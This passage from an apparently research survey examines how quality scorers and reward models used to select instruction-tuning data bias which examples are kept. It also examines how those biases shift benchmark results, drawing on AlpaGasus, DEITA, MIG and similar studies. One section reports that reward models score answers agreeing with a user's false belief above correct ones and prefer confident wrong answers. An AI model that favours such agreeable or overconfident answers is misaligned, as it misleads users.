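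These splits do not keep the content of the answers constant, so the pairs in which the better answer is shorter may be harder to judge. A clearer example comes from two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One gave the correct explanation in two plain sentences. The other had several paragraphs, bold text and a cheerful opening, but blamed an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the wrong answer slightly higher (−3.0312 against −3.0468), whereas a useful scorer should have put the correct answer well ahead.

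The results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, are worse. FsfairX picked the better answer 88.4% of the time when that answer also had the more elaborate style, but only 49.8% of the time when the worse answer had it. INF's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 52.4%. So a model that hardly reacted to length on RewardBench was still close to chance when the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

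Reward models also tend to favor a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. A developer who selects data with such a model will tend to discard responses that admit doubt, even when the doubt is reasonable.

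Reward models also tend to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. When a user in a training example states a false belief, a response that goes along with it may therefore outscore one that corrects it.

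Rewards are also related, more weakly, to which model wrote the response. Fein and colleagues estimated how typical each response was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated these estimates with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. Many pools mix responses from several models, so a small part of an example's score may reflect the style of the model that wrote it.

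IFD can be sensitive to a single word. In one example from Fu and colleagues, replacing "average" with "mean" in an instruction that asked for the average of four integers made the IFD drop sharply, although the task was the same. One example doesn't show how common this is, but a further experiment suggests that it matters. Fu and colleagues added small random changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the scoring model and measured how much the score varied. Among high-scoring examples, models trained on those with the least stable scores averaged 2.3 to 4.9 points lower on six checked benchmarks than models trained on those with the most stable scores.

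### Tied scores

In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) started with about 300,000 examples from five pools and tested selection methods on 123,786 that GPT-4o-mini had rated low. DEITA's quality scorer gave every single-turn example they considered a score of 3, so its scores could not be used to rank them.

DEITA multiplies an example's quality score by its complexity score, so if the quality score is always 3, only complexity determines the ranking. The complexity scorer reads only the instruction, so in that case the response has no effect on an example's rank.

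The cause of the ties is unclear. These examples had already received low ratings, so their quality probably varied less than in a normal pool. But DEITA's quality score is a weighted average of six probabilities, so different texts should almost never get exactly the same score. Rounding or a default value in the software may be responsible. The ties may not have done much harm here. When Yang and colleagues replaced the quality scores with their own ratings, which did vary, a Qwen model's average on four benchmarks fell from 65.9 to 65.3. Each figure comes from a single training run.

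LLM raters produce ties more often, as ChatGPT did for AlpaGasus. When Yang and colleagues applied a version of that method with GPT-4o-mini as the rater, 55,530 examples shared the highest rating. Their budget was 54,888 examples, so they chose among the tied examples at random. This left out only 642, so chance made little difference. With a budget of 10,000, they would have randomly chosen fewer than one in five of the top-rated examples.

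### Grades that change with the prompt

An LLM rater's grade also depends on parts of the prompt unrelated to the example. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by keeping the responses fixed and changing the rest of the prompt. They studied LLM judges that graded responses from 1 to 5, which is essentially the same task an LLM rater has.

Their standard prompt described the grades in order from 1 to 5 and gave no reference answer. The table shows the share of grades that changed under five other prompts, for 2,780 responses from a benchmark called BiGGen Bench:

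| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade descriptions run from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Grade descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters instead of digits | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of digits | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| A reference answer with full marks | 45.5% | 36.5% |

The models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so the changes in grades came mainly from the prompts. Most of the changes were small. Reversing the grade descriptions changed about a quarter of GPT-4o's grades, typically by one point, for an average change of 0.29 points across all grades. But one point on a five-point scale can decide whether an example gets into the training set, and because the other grades stayed the same, the ranking of the examples changed too.

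The models were also biased towards particular grades. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses under the standard prompt, and GPT-4o favoured a 4. This is one reason for the large groups of tied examples. When the prompt included a reference answer graded between 1 and 4, several models tended to give the response the same grade.

Changing the prompt can change grades without making them worse. GPT-4o's grades on BiGGen Bench correlated with human grades at 0.57 under the standard prompt and 0.59 when the grade descriptions were in random order. Adding a reference answer with full marks changed the most grades for GPT-4o, but it also gave some of the best agreement with people. The usual prompt is therefore one of several reasonable choices, and a developer who picks another may get a noticeably different training set. Larger models generally gave more stable grades, as the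 table suggests.

### When longer answers are better

A preference for long or well-structured responses can be justified. A solution that shows its working is longer than a bare answer and can teach a model more. Numbered steps can make a procedure easier to follow. If better responses tend to be longer, a good scorer will give higher scores to long responses.

Fu and colleagues used several methods to choose 5% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, then compared the trained models on eight benchmarks. Training on the longest responses gave a Llama model an average score of 46.8, compared with 45.6 for DEITA's selection and 43.0 for a random one. For a Qwen model, the averages were 56.9, 56.0 and 49.7, in the same order.

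Xia and colleagues tried a similar rule on two much larger pools. They grouped the examples by similarity and selected from each group by length. The table shows averages over five checked benchmarks, with the range for five random selections of the same size:

| Base model | Pool | Selected by length | Random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | OpenHermes | 56.2 | 51.6 to 54.0 |
| Llama3-8B | WildChat | 55.5 | 52.8 to 54.4 |
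| Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes | 58.2 | 57.0 to 59.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | WildChat | 58.6 | 58.5 to 59.6 |

The rule helped Llama3-8B on both pools but did not help Qwen2-7B, which was already the stronger model. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts. Neither experiment shows that long responses are better per token, since a set of long examples also gives the model more text to learn from. Still, removing a scorer's length preference entirely might make its selections worse.

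A correlation between score and length is therefore weak evidence of bias, and it can even have the opposite sign from the bias. Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, among those that penalise length when the content is the same. Yet they found a positive correlation of 0.27 between its rewards and length on RewardBench 2, a varied set of prompts and answers, probably because the longer answers there were often better in other ways or answered different kinds of prompts.

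### How to tell a bias from a real difference

A better test keeps the content the same and changes only the format. The tester takes a correct and an incorrect response to one instruction and prepares a short and a long version of each. The scorer then rates all four. These scores are invented:

| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Incorrect response | 1.2 | 2.3 |

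Correct responses score 0.8 higher than incorrect ones at either length, and long responses score 1.1 higher than short ones whether or not they are correct. The scorer can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it would still rank the long wrong response above the short correct one. If length had no effect, the two columns would be the same. Repeating the test on many instructions shows whether the pattern is general. The GSM8K experiment by Fein and colleagues used three of these four versions, leaving out the long incorrect one.

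It is hard to test whether a scorer rewards length itself, because an expanded solution may contain a new mistake or a useful explanation that the short one lacked. Math problems are convenient because the final answer is easy to check, but most instruction data consists of open-ended requests with no single right answer. Formatting is easier to test because a tester can remove bolding or merge paragraphs without changing a word, so any change in the score must come from the format.

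Even a clean result shows only what the scorer responds to, not whether the format matters for training. To find that out, the developer can train one model on the short versions of a set of correct responses and another on the long versions, then compare them on the benchmarks. If they do equally well, the scorer's preference for the long versions was a bias. If the long versions produce a better model, the preference was justified for that base model and those benchmarks.

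## How does a scorer's preference turn into a gap between benchmarks?

A scorer's preferences affect benchmark results by changing which examples the model trains on. If a scorer rates one kind of example slightly too low, selection removes more of that kind than of others, and the model learns less from those examples. Results may then fall on the benchmark that tests that kind of task and rise on others.

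### What a high score contains

One way to describe an example's score is as a sum of three parts:

*s* = *q* + *b* + *e*

Here *q* is the example's true value for training, *b* is a bonus (or a penalty, if negative) that the scorer gives to every example of that type, and *e* is the remaining error for this example. For a scorer that favours long answers, *b* is positive for essays and negative for one-line sums. Treating *q* as a fixed property of the example is a simplification.

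Ranking by *s* selects for all three parts, so an example can rank high because it is good, because the scorer favours its type, or because the scorer happened to overrate it. If *q* and *e* are independent and have the same variance, an example that scores 2 points above the average for its type is only about 1 point better than average, and the other point is error.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had identified. Three of them are relevant here:

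- **Regressional Goodhart** occurs when a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so that selecting on the proxy also selects for error. This corresponds to *e*.
- **Causal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy responds to a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. This corresponds to *b*.
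- **Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection goes so far that the chosen examples lie outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal.

If the scorer is equally error-prone on every type of example, *e* makes selection less useful for all of them. The type bonus *b* gives some types of task more places in the training set and others fewer, so it is the more likely cause of uneven gains.

### A small bias and a small budget

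Imagine a pool of 100,000 examples, half chat and half math, with the same true quality in both halves. The scores in each half follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but math examples score 0.5 lower on average. This is a modest bias, since a random math example still outscores a random chat example 36% of the time. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps the top scorers:

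| Budget | Examples kept | Math share | Math examples | Math examples without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Top 5% | 5,000 | 26% | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 500 |

The bias is the same in every row, but its effect grows as the budget shrinks. Math makes up about 47% of the examples that score close to 0, 25% of those close to 2 and 16% of those close to 3. A small budget selects only the highest-scoring examples, where the imbalance is greatest. The size of this effect depends on the bell-curve shape of the score distribution. If high scores thinned out exponentially instead, the math share would level off at about a third for small budgets.

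The problem barely shows in the average quality of the selected set. Suppose again that *q* and *e* contribute equally to the spread of scores within each type. The true value of the top 5% then averages 1.00 points above the pool's average, compared with 1.03 for a scorer that makes the same errors but has no bias against math. The loss is tiny, although the set contains only about half as many math examples. The selected math examples are better than the selected chat examples, averaging 1.16 compared with 0.95, because they had to score high enough to offset the penalty. This may make up for part of the shortage.

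### The AlpaGasus case

AlpaGasus, which was trained on the Alpaca examples that ChatGPT graded 4.5 or higher, shows how hard it is to trace a benchmark gap to a scorer. Chen and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version with a model trained on all of Alpaca, using GPT-4 as the judge and 218 prompts covering 29 skills. AlpaGasus did as well or better on 22 skills but had no advantage on the other seven, which included coding.

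To explain this, Chen and colleagues counted the training examples that mentioned Java, C++, C# or Python. Selection removed 633 of the 718 in Alpaca, or 88.16%, while it removed 82.25% of the whole pool. This left 85 coding examples, whereas removal at the average rate would have left about 127. They concluded that losing coding data had made the model weaker at coding than at other skills, and that training data should stay balanced across categories.

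The counts support this explanation only in part. AlpaGasus keeps less than a fifth of the pool, so about 591 of the 633 coding examples it removed would have been lost at the average rate. The grades account for the other 42. Since the rival model had trained on all 718 coding examples, most of any coding gap could come from the smaller training set. The keyword count is also rough, since it misses programs in SQL, for example, and would include a question about the island of Java. The test had only seven or eight prompts per skill on average.

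Chen and colleagues also ran four checked benchmarks, this time with a random baseline of about 9,000 examples. DROP, the only one not described earlier, tests reading comprehension with questions that require steps such as counting. All results are percentages:

| Benchmark | Model size | AlpaGasus | Random baseline | All of Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7B | 12.20 | 11.59 | 11.69 |
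| HumanEval | 13B | 15.86 | 15.24 | 15.74 |
| MMLU | 7B | 38.78 | 36.93 | 40.86 |
| MMLU | 13B | 46.12 | 44.98 | 47.89 |
| BBH | 7B | 33.76 | 31.89 | 33.01 |
| BBH | 13B | 38.92 | 38.60 | 38.67 |
| DROP | 7B | 26.03 | 25.88 | 25.87 |
| DROP | 13B | 34.40 | 33.40 | 33.84 |

The HumanEval results don't fit the coding explanation well. AlpaGasus had about a third fewer coding examples than a random selection would normally contain, yet at both model sizes it solved one more of the 164 problems. One problem is too few to count as a gain, but there is no sign of a loss. When Chen and colleagues filtered Dolly the same way, the 13B model solved 14.92% of the problems, compared with 10.98% for its random baseline.

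On MMLU, AlpaGasus did 1 to 2 points better than the random baselines but about 2 points worse than the models trained on all of Alpaca. The scorer's grades seem to have helped, while the smaller amount of data hurt.

The AlpaGasus evidence for a loss of coding ability is therefore weak, but the mechanism Chen and colleagues proposed is plausible. Selection can affect benchmark scores by leaving fewer examples of a task, changing the style of the responses, or making the training set less varied.

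### Fewer examples of a task

How much performance drops when examples are removed depends on the task. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, trained LLaMA models on math solutions, programming exercises and chatbot conversations, using amounts from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. Chat ability, which they measured with MT-Bench, emerged with about 1,000 examples and improved slowly after that. GSM8K scores kept rising with more math data at every model size. HumanEval scores were irregular for the two smaller models but rose fairly steadily for the 33-billion-parameter one.

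In the top-5% selection above, the bias adds 1,200 chat examples and removes 1,200 math examples. Given these findings, the extra chat data would help little, because the unbiased selection already has 2,500 chat examples. Losing the math data would probably lower the result on GSM8K. A bias of the same size against chat would do less harm.

Dong and colleagues also kept the math and programming data fixed while changing the amount of chat data. GSM8K results changed little, but HumanEval results fluctuated. For math, the number of examples seems to matter more than their share of the training set. A large selection may therefore still include enough math examples even if the scorer is biased against them.

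Strong evidence that a change in the mix can produce uneven results comes from pretraining. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and studied how quality filters changed the proportions. One filter was the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational value. They trained models with a billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and obtained these results, in percent:

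| Benchmark | What it tests | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 30.3 | 34.3 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 62.2 | 71.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 34.0 | 42.3 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 57.5 | 56.0 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| SIQA | Social common sense | 49.9 | 47.9 |

Wettig and colleagues then drew documents at random while matching the filtered text's proportions of topics and formats. This recovered 73% of the filter's gain on MMLU and 84% of its average gain over nine benchmarks, so most of the gain came from the change in the mix of topics and formats. A second filter looks for text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. For this filter, matching the mix recovered only 56% of the MMLU gain and 35% of the average gain, so much of its gain depended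 on which documents it chose within each category. This result only partly fits the view of Nait Saada and colleagues that such classifiers largely measure similarity of style or subject.

A comparable experiment in instruction tuning gave less clear results. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) combined about 100,000 examples from each of two pools, Tulu and SmolTalk, and kept about 80,000 with the highest ratings for the request and high scores for the response. Requests for information made up 12% of the selected set, compared with 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. A Llama model trained on the selected set solved 48.76% of HumanEval, less than models trained on either sample alone (50.61% and 52.44%).

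Djuhera and colleagues then relaxed the thresholds slightly and added 3,000 examples from categories that had shrunk. HumanEval rose to 51.22%, a gain of four problems, and GSM8K rose from 66.64% to 69.45%. But IFEval, which they had also hoped to improve, fell from 64.38% to 63.94%. The categories they had identified as depleted were mainly information seeking, advice, creative writing and reasoning, so it is not obvious why programming improved. They also did not compare their selection with a random selection of 80,000 examples.

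Scores can favour different tasks even when they come from the same measurements. Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, estimated how much each of a model's internal units contributed to predicting an example. One score measured how widely the contributions were spread, and the other measured their average strength. To compare the selections, Le used an enrichment ratio:

enrichment of a task = its share of the selected set / its share of the pool

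In AlpaGasus, this ratio was 0.67 for coding. Le's first score had a ratio of 1.82 for math and 3.05 for understanding tables. The second had a ratio of 2.29 for a general multitask category and 2.13 for multilingual examples.

More data that resembles a benchmark does not guarantee a gain on it. Le measured how close each selected set was in meaning to five benchmarks. Closeness correlated with the gain at 0.53 on a shortened GSM8K, but only weakly on the other four. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that some links between training data and tasks held for every base model, while others varied substantially. According to *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a data mix that improves one benchmark often worsens results on others in the same category,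 such as common-sense reasoning.

### A changed style of response

A selection can keep every type of task in its original proportion and still change how the model writes. The AlpaGasus grades suggest how. ChatGPT gave a 4.0, below the 4.5 cut-off, to both a comparison of commercial and investment banks and a summary of how economists use statistics. It commented that the comparison was mostly accurate but needed more specific examples, and it made a similar comment about the summary.

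These comments may not be the real reasons for the grades, because ChatGPT wrote each grade before its comment. It also gave a 5.0 to "Good luck" as a translation of "Bonne chance", so it did not reward length alone. But if it often marked down open-ended responses for lack of detail, the selected set would have taught the model to write more detailed answers.

Detailed answers have an advantage on many judged benchmarks. In their main evaluation, Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The rater and the judge may therefore have rewarded some of the same features. Detail in itself earns no credit on checked benchmarks, so a change of style can produce a large gain on AlpacaEval and none on GSM8K. It could even lower the IFEval score if the model starts to exceed word limits.

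Style probably doesn't account for all of AlpaGasus's lead over Alpaca. The lead remained when Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdict, although GPT-4 may not have followed that instruction fully. Three people also compared the 13B models' answers to 160 prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied the rest. These people may also have liked the extra detail, but if so, it was a real improvement for them.

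### Less variety among the top scorers

The formula *s* = *q* + *b* + *e* treats each example's value as independent of the others. On that assumption, a stricter cut-off should keep raising the average value of the selected data. In the worked example, the average rises from 1.00 for the top 5% to 1.30 for the top 1%. But experiments with pretraining data have found that a stricter cut-off can make results worse.

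He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, rated web text on 11 qualities, including coherence, depth of knowledge and factual accuracy. They formed pools ranging from the top-scoring 100 billion tokens to the top-scoring 900 billion, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each. The highest-scoring data gave the worst results, and sampling from a broader range of scores improved performance.

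He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. They represented each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and found that texts in the top-scoring pool were more alike than texts in the larger pools. After training on many similar texts, a model may learn little from another, even an excellent one. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate variety, because a broader pool can also have a different mix of subjects and fewer overrated texts.

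When He and colleagues averaged the ratings into a single score, the top-scoring data did better than a random selection on ARC-Easy (64.8% against 62.7%). It did worse on HellaSwag (53.3% against 58.3%) and much worse on SIQA (71.9% against 85.5%).

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, had found a similar pattern with a simpler filter, a classifier that favoured web text resembling the OpenWebText2 collection. Gao trained models on equal amounts of text, using filter settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. As the filter discarded more, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell, and the best setting differed from task to task.

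Gao suggested regressional Goodhart as the cause, but a follow-up test suggests that a type bonus also contributed. The share of text resembling books stayed about the same until the filter discarded roughly 60% of the documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Because the filter was removing whole kinds of text, less variety and fewer examples of a task may be partly the same problem.

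Large scoring errors could also make strict selection harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that pushing a proxy higher can make the true result worse if extreme differences between the proxy and the goal are common enough. In data selection, a few badly overrated examples would matter little in the top half of a pool but could make up much of the top 1%.

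Some scores become less accurate when a developer uses them to choose the whole training set. The score in *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) estimates how much an example helps when added to a random set. A set of top-scoring examples may differ greatly from a random one, so the estimates may no longer apply. The paper therefore also tests sets that are half top-scoring and half random examples, which keeps them closer to a random set and preserves their variety.

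Variety matters in instruction tuning as well. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) built 53 training sets and found a strong correlation between a new measure of their variety and the performance of models trained on them. But choosing top scorers can still work well. In their work on answer divergence, Li and colleagues scored examples by how much a model's own sampled answers varied, and training on the 10,000 highest-ranked examples clearly beat training on 10,000 from the middle or bottom. Their method divides the pool into bins and takes the top scorers from each, which may preserve variety that a single ranking would lose.

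## On which benchmarks does score-based selection gain, and on which does it lose?

In published comparisons, score-based selection improves scores most consistently on AlpacaEval and lowers them most consistently on IFEval. Results on math and programming range from severe losses to clear gains, depending on the scorer, the data pool and the base model.

### One pool, three base models

The most detailed comparison is in *MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group from AlpaGasus. *MIG* proposes a method that balances quality with variety and tests it alongside existing methods. Its main pool was the training data for Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The pool contains 939,000 examples from 19 sources. About 36% of the examples are math and 15% are programming, according to *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and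 colleagues, 2025).

Chen and colleagues used each method to choose 50,000 examples, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on them for three epochs (passes through the data). An open judge model, CompassJudger-1-32B, graded the answers on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WildBench. The checked benchmarks included ARC, a set of school science questions.

The table shows gains over the random baseline. MT-Bench differences are multiplied by ten and WildBench differences are halved to put all figures on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues give IFD results only for Llama.

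| Benchmark | Llama, IFD | Llama, DEITA | Llama, CaR | Mistral, DEITA | Mistral, CaR | Qwen, DEITA | Qwen, CaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +3.7 | +1.6 | +4.0 | +3.0 | +6.1 | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MT-Bench | −0.3 | −2.3 | −1.1 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| WildBench | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.7 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| GSM8K | −9.3 | +3.7 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −2.6 | +5.4 | +6.9 |
| HumanEval | −1.8 | −1.8 | +1.2 | −30.5 | −32.9 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
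| IFEval | −7.4 | +3.3 | −4.3 | −0.9 | −9.8 | +0.7 | −7.8 |
| MMLU | +0.5 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| BBH | −1.2 | +1.3 | +4.2 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| ARC | +1.7 | +4.7 | +4.7 | +8.1 | −3.4 | +3.7 | +6.4 |

AlpacaEval scores improved in six of the seven cases. Results on the other judged benchmarks were less consistent. All three Llama selections scored slightly below random selection on MT-Bench, and both Qwen selections scored below it on WildBench. A gain on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that a chat model is better in general.

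Selecting data by IFD for Llama shows the trade-off most clearly. Compared with random selection, it raised the AlpacaEval result from 8.57 to 12.30 but lowered IFEval from 61.00 to 53.60 and GSM8K from 70.36 to 61.03, a drop of about 123 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems.

A selection can lose math ability more easily than chat ability, perhaps because a model keeps learning from additional math and programming examples long after more data has stopped improving its chat answers. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama on the whole pool of 939,000 examples instead of 50,000 random ones, its AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 8.57 to 8.94, but GSM8K rose from 70.36 to 83.40 and HumanEval from 51.22 to 63.41. Dong and colleagues also found that chat ability needs relatively few examples.

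These figures come from a single random selection, so small gains could be chance. The random baseline's overall average on Llama also varied with training length. It was 49.78 after two epochs, 51.81 after three and 50.68 after four, a range of about 2 points, while DEITA's overall lead over it was only 1.0 point.

DEITA also applies its similarity filter, and CaR takes some examples from each of several hundred clusters, so only the IFD column shows the effect of ranking by score alone.

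### The collapse on HumanEval

The largest losses in the table are on HumanEval with Mistral. The random baseline solved 69 of the 164 problems (42.07%), while the model trained on DEITA's selection solved 19 (11.59%) and the one trained on CaR's solved 15 (9.15%). On AlpacaEval, both models beat the baseline's 5.84, with scores of 8.82 for DEITA and 11.93 for CaR.

The Llama results do not fit the obvious explanation, a shortage of programming examples. Llama and Mistral probably trained on the same selected examples, because neither method's scorer depends on the model being trained, and DEITA's similarity filter used Llama's internal representations. Yet Llama solved 49.39% of HumanEval with DEITA's selection and 52.44% with CaR's, close to its random baseline of 51.22%.

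Results on the judged benchmarks are also evidence against a general loss of programming ability. MT-Bench and WildBench both include coding tasks, and Mistral improved on both benchmarks with either selection.

The models may instead have presented their code differently. HumanEval runs the model's output, so an evaluation script may fail to extract a correct function if an explanation surrounds it or the indentation is wrong. An LLM judge can read the same answer without difficulty. The failed answers would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues do not publish them.

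Two other selections support the view that quality scores were not the only cause. ZIP, which uses no quality score and selects data that compresses poorly, did even worse with Mistral, at 3.05%. QDIT uses DEITA's scores but also favors selections that represent the whole pool, and it reached 42.68%.

On Mistral, DEITA averaged 56.0 over all six checked benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for random selection. Without HumanEval, DEITA would lead by 64.9 to 63.4. CaR would still trail random selection, at 60.9, largely because of its loss on IFEval.

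### Gains on both kinds of benchmark

Score-based selection sometimes improves both checked and judged results. On Llama with the Tulu 3 pool, DEITA raised the checked average from 64.25 to 66.15 and the judged average very slightly, from 39.36 to 39.50. Chen and colleagues also had each method choose 50,000 examples from the OpenHermes pool. DEITA again raised both averages, from 55.69 to 57.36 on checked benchmarks and from 32.99 to 36.80 on judged ones.

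On OpenHermes, DEITA gained 9.6 points over random selection on GSM8K and 6.8 on MMLU, but lost 5.4 on ARC and 3.1 on HumanEval. The MMLU gain may come more from a weak random baseline than from DEITA's selection. The baseline scored only 51.23, while training on the full pool gave 64.99, and a random sample is unlikely to have erased so much knowledge. Without MMLU, DEITA's average lead on the checked benchmarks shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.7.

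Qwen2.5 also did well with selected data on the checked benchmarks, but a misprint obscures this. The paper gives its random baseline an average of 75.53 on these benchmarks, higher than DEITA (75.14) or CaR (74.47). The six results in that row average 73.53, and the paper's overall average for the row, 57.32, is consistent only with that figure. With the correction, DEITA, CaR, QDIT and a tag-based method called #InsTag all beat random selection.

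Qwen2.5 had no collapse like Mistral's. DEITA's gains ranged from −0.8 to +5.4 points on Qwen2.5 and from −30.5 to +8.1 on Mistral. Qwen2.5 was already strong at math and programming, so it probably depended less on the selected examples for those skills. Training it on the whole Tulu 3 pool instead of a random 50,000 examples raised its GSM8K score by only 4.6 points, compared with 13.0 for Llama, and slightly lowered its HumanEval score. A stronger base model does not prevent every loss, though, since Qwen2.5 still lost 7.8 points on IFEval with CaR.

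### A pool made mostly of conversations

Chen and colleagues found a clearer split between judged and checked benchmarks on a third pool, X_sota. It combines 306,000 examples, mainly chatbot conversations, from WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT. Each method chose 6,000 examples for training Llama 3.1 8B. #InsTag favours instructions that a language model has given many descriptive tags, and also aims to cover as many different tags as possible.

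| Benchmark | Random | #InsTag | DEITA | CaR | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judged average** | **29.94** | **31.89** | **31.60** | **31.86** | **32.52** |
| **Checked average** | **49.69** | **46.19** | **48.70** | **48.43** | **49.10** |
| GSM8K | 32.07 | 36.62 | 27.67 | 20.92 | 29.95 |
| HumanEval | 42.69 | 28.66 | 40.24 | 46.95 | 41.46 |
| IFEval | 41.96 | 40.85 | 38.26 | 38.26 | 36.97 |
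| MMLU | 62.31 | 55.11 | 63.36 | 62.68 | 63.22 |
| BBH | 58.12 | 51.82 | 50.82 | 48.90 | 51.48 |
| ARC | 61.02 | 64.07 | 71.86 | 72.88 | 71.53 |

All four methods beat random selection on the judged average but did worse than it on the checked average. Chen and colleagues suggest that quality measures such as DEITA scores and tag counts favour long samples with several turns. Such samples help with chat, but math and programming examples usually have a single turn, so they are selected less often.

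DEITA sums complexity scores over the turns of a dialogue, which gives this hypothesis some support. A longer conversation also gives #InsTag more to tag. The explanation is less obvious for CaR, which had the largest loss on GSM8K even though its scorer neither sums scores over turns nor counts tags.

The losses only partly match the hypothesis. #InsTag lost 14 points on HumanEval but gained 4.6 on GSM8K, while CaR gained 4.3 on HumanEval and lost 11.2 on GSM8K. BBH and IFEval were the only benchmarks on which all four methods lost, with losses of 6.3 to 9.2 points on BBH. Without BBH, DEITA, CaR and QDIT would all have slightly higher checked averages than random selection. Leaving out ARC instead would put their averages much further below random selection's.

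The other pools are a harder test. More than half of Tulu 3 is math or programming, so a scorer that favours long conversations could displace many short examples. Yet DEITA raised Llama's GSM8K score by 3.7 points with Tulu 3 and 9.6 with OpenHermes, and Qwen2.5's by 5.4.

The number of examples may explain the difference. A random selection of 50,000 from Tulu 3 contains about 17,800 math examples. DEITA could discard many of these and still leave enough for the model to improve, especially if the remaining ones were good. A selection of 6,000 from a pool of conversations can spare far fewer. Chen and colleagues do not report how many turns or math problems each method selected, so their hypothesis is plausible but untested.

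### Requirements and short answers

The losses on IFEval are more consistent than those on math or programming. CaR trailed random selection on IFEval by 3.3 to 9.8 points in all five of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, which covered three base models on Tulu 3 and Llama on the two other pools. QDIT also trailed in all five, by 0.9 to 7.2 points. Both methods beat random selection on AlpacaEval in all five comparisons. DEITA had three small gains and two losses on IFEval.

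A scorer that favours detailed responses could cause this pattern. A good response to a request for fewer than 50 words, for example, is short and may look unremarkable. Tulu 3 also includes about 30,000 examples made specifically for instruction following, and a random selection of 50,000 from the dataset would contain about 1,600 of them. If a scorer ranks them low, the model is trained on fewer examples of meeting such requirements. Neither explanation has direct evidence, because Chen and colleagues do not break the selections down by source.

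In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, IFD, DEITA, NUGGETS, SelectIT and the paper's own method produced gains on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, where training on the full pool consistently did best. The paper concludes that following instructions depends more on the coverage and amount of data than on its quality.

The smaller amount of data alone may explain that result. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on 50,000 random examples instead of all of Tulu 3 lowered IFEval scores by 6.1 points for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen2.5. CaR's losses were in addition to this drop, since they were measured against a random baseline with the same number of examples.

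Benchmarks with short answers can show even larger losses. Ivison and colleagues tested IFD on Llama 2 7B with 5.8 million examples from an unfiltered version of the data behind Tulu 2, an earlier model in the same series. They also drew a smaller pool of 200,000 examples from this data. Two of their benchmarks, SQuAD (which uses Wikipedia articles) and TydiQA (which has questions in several languages), ask for an answer contained in a passage.

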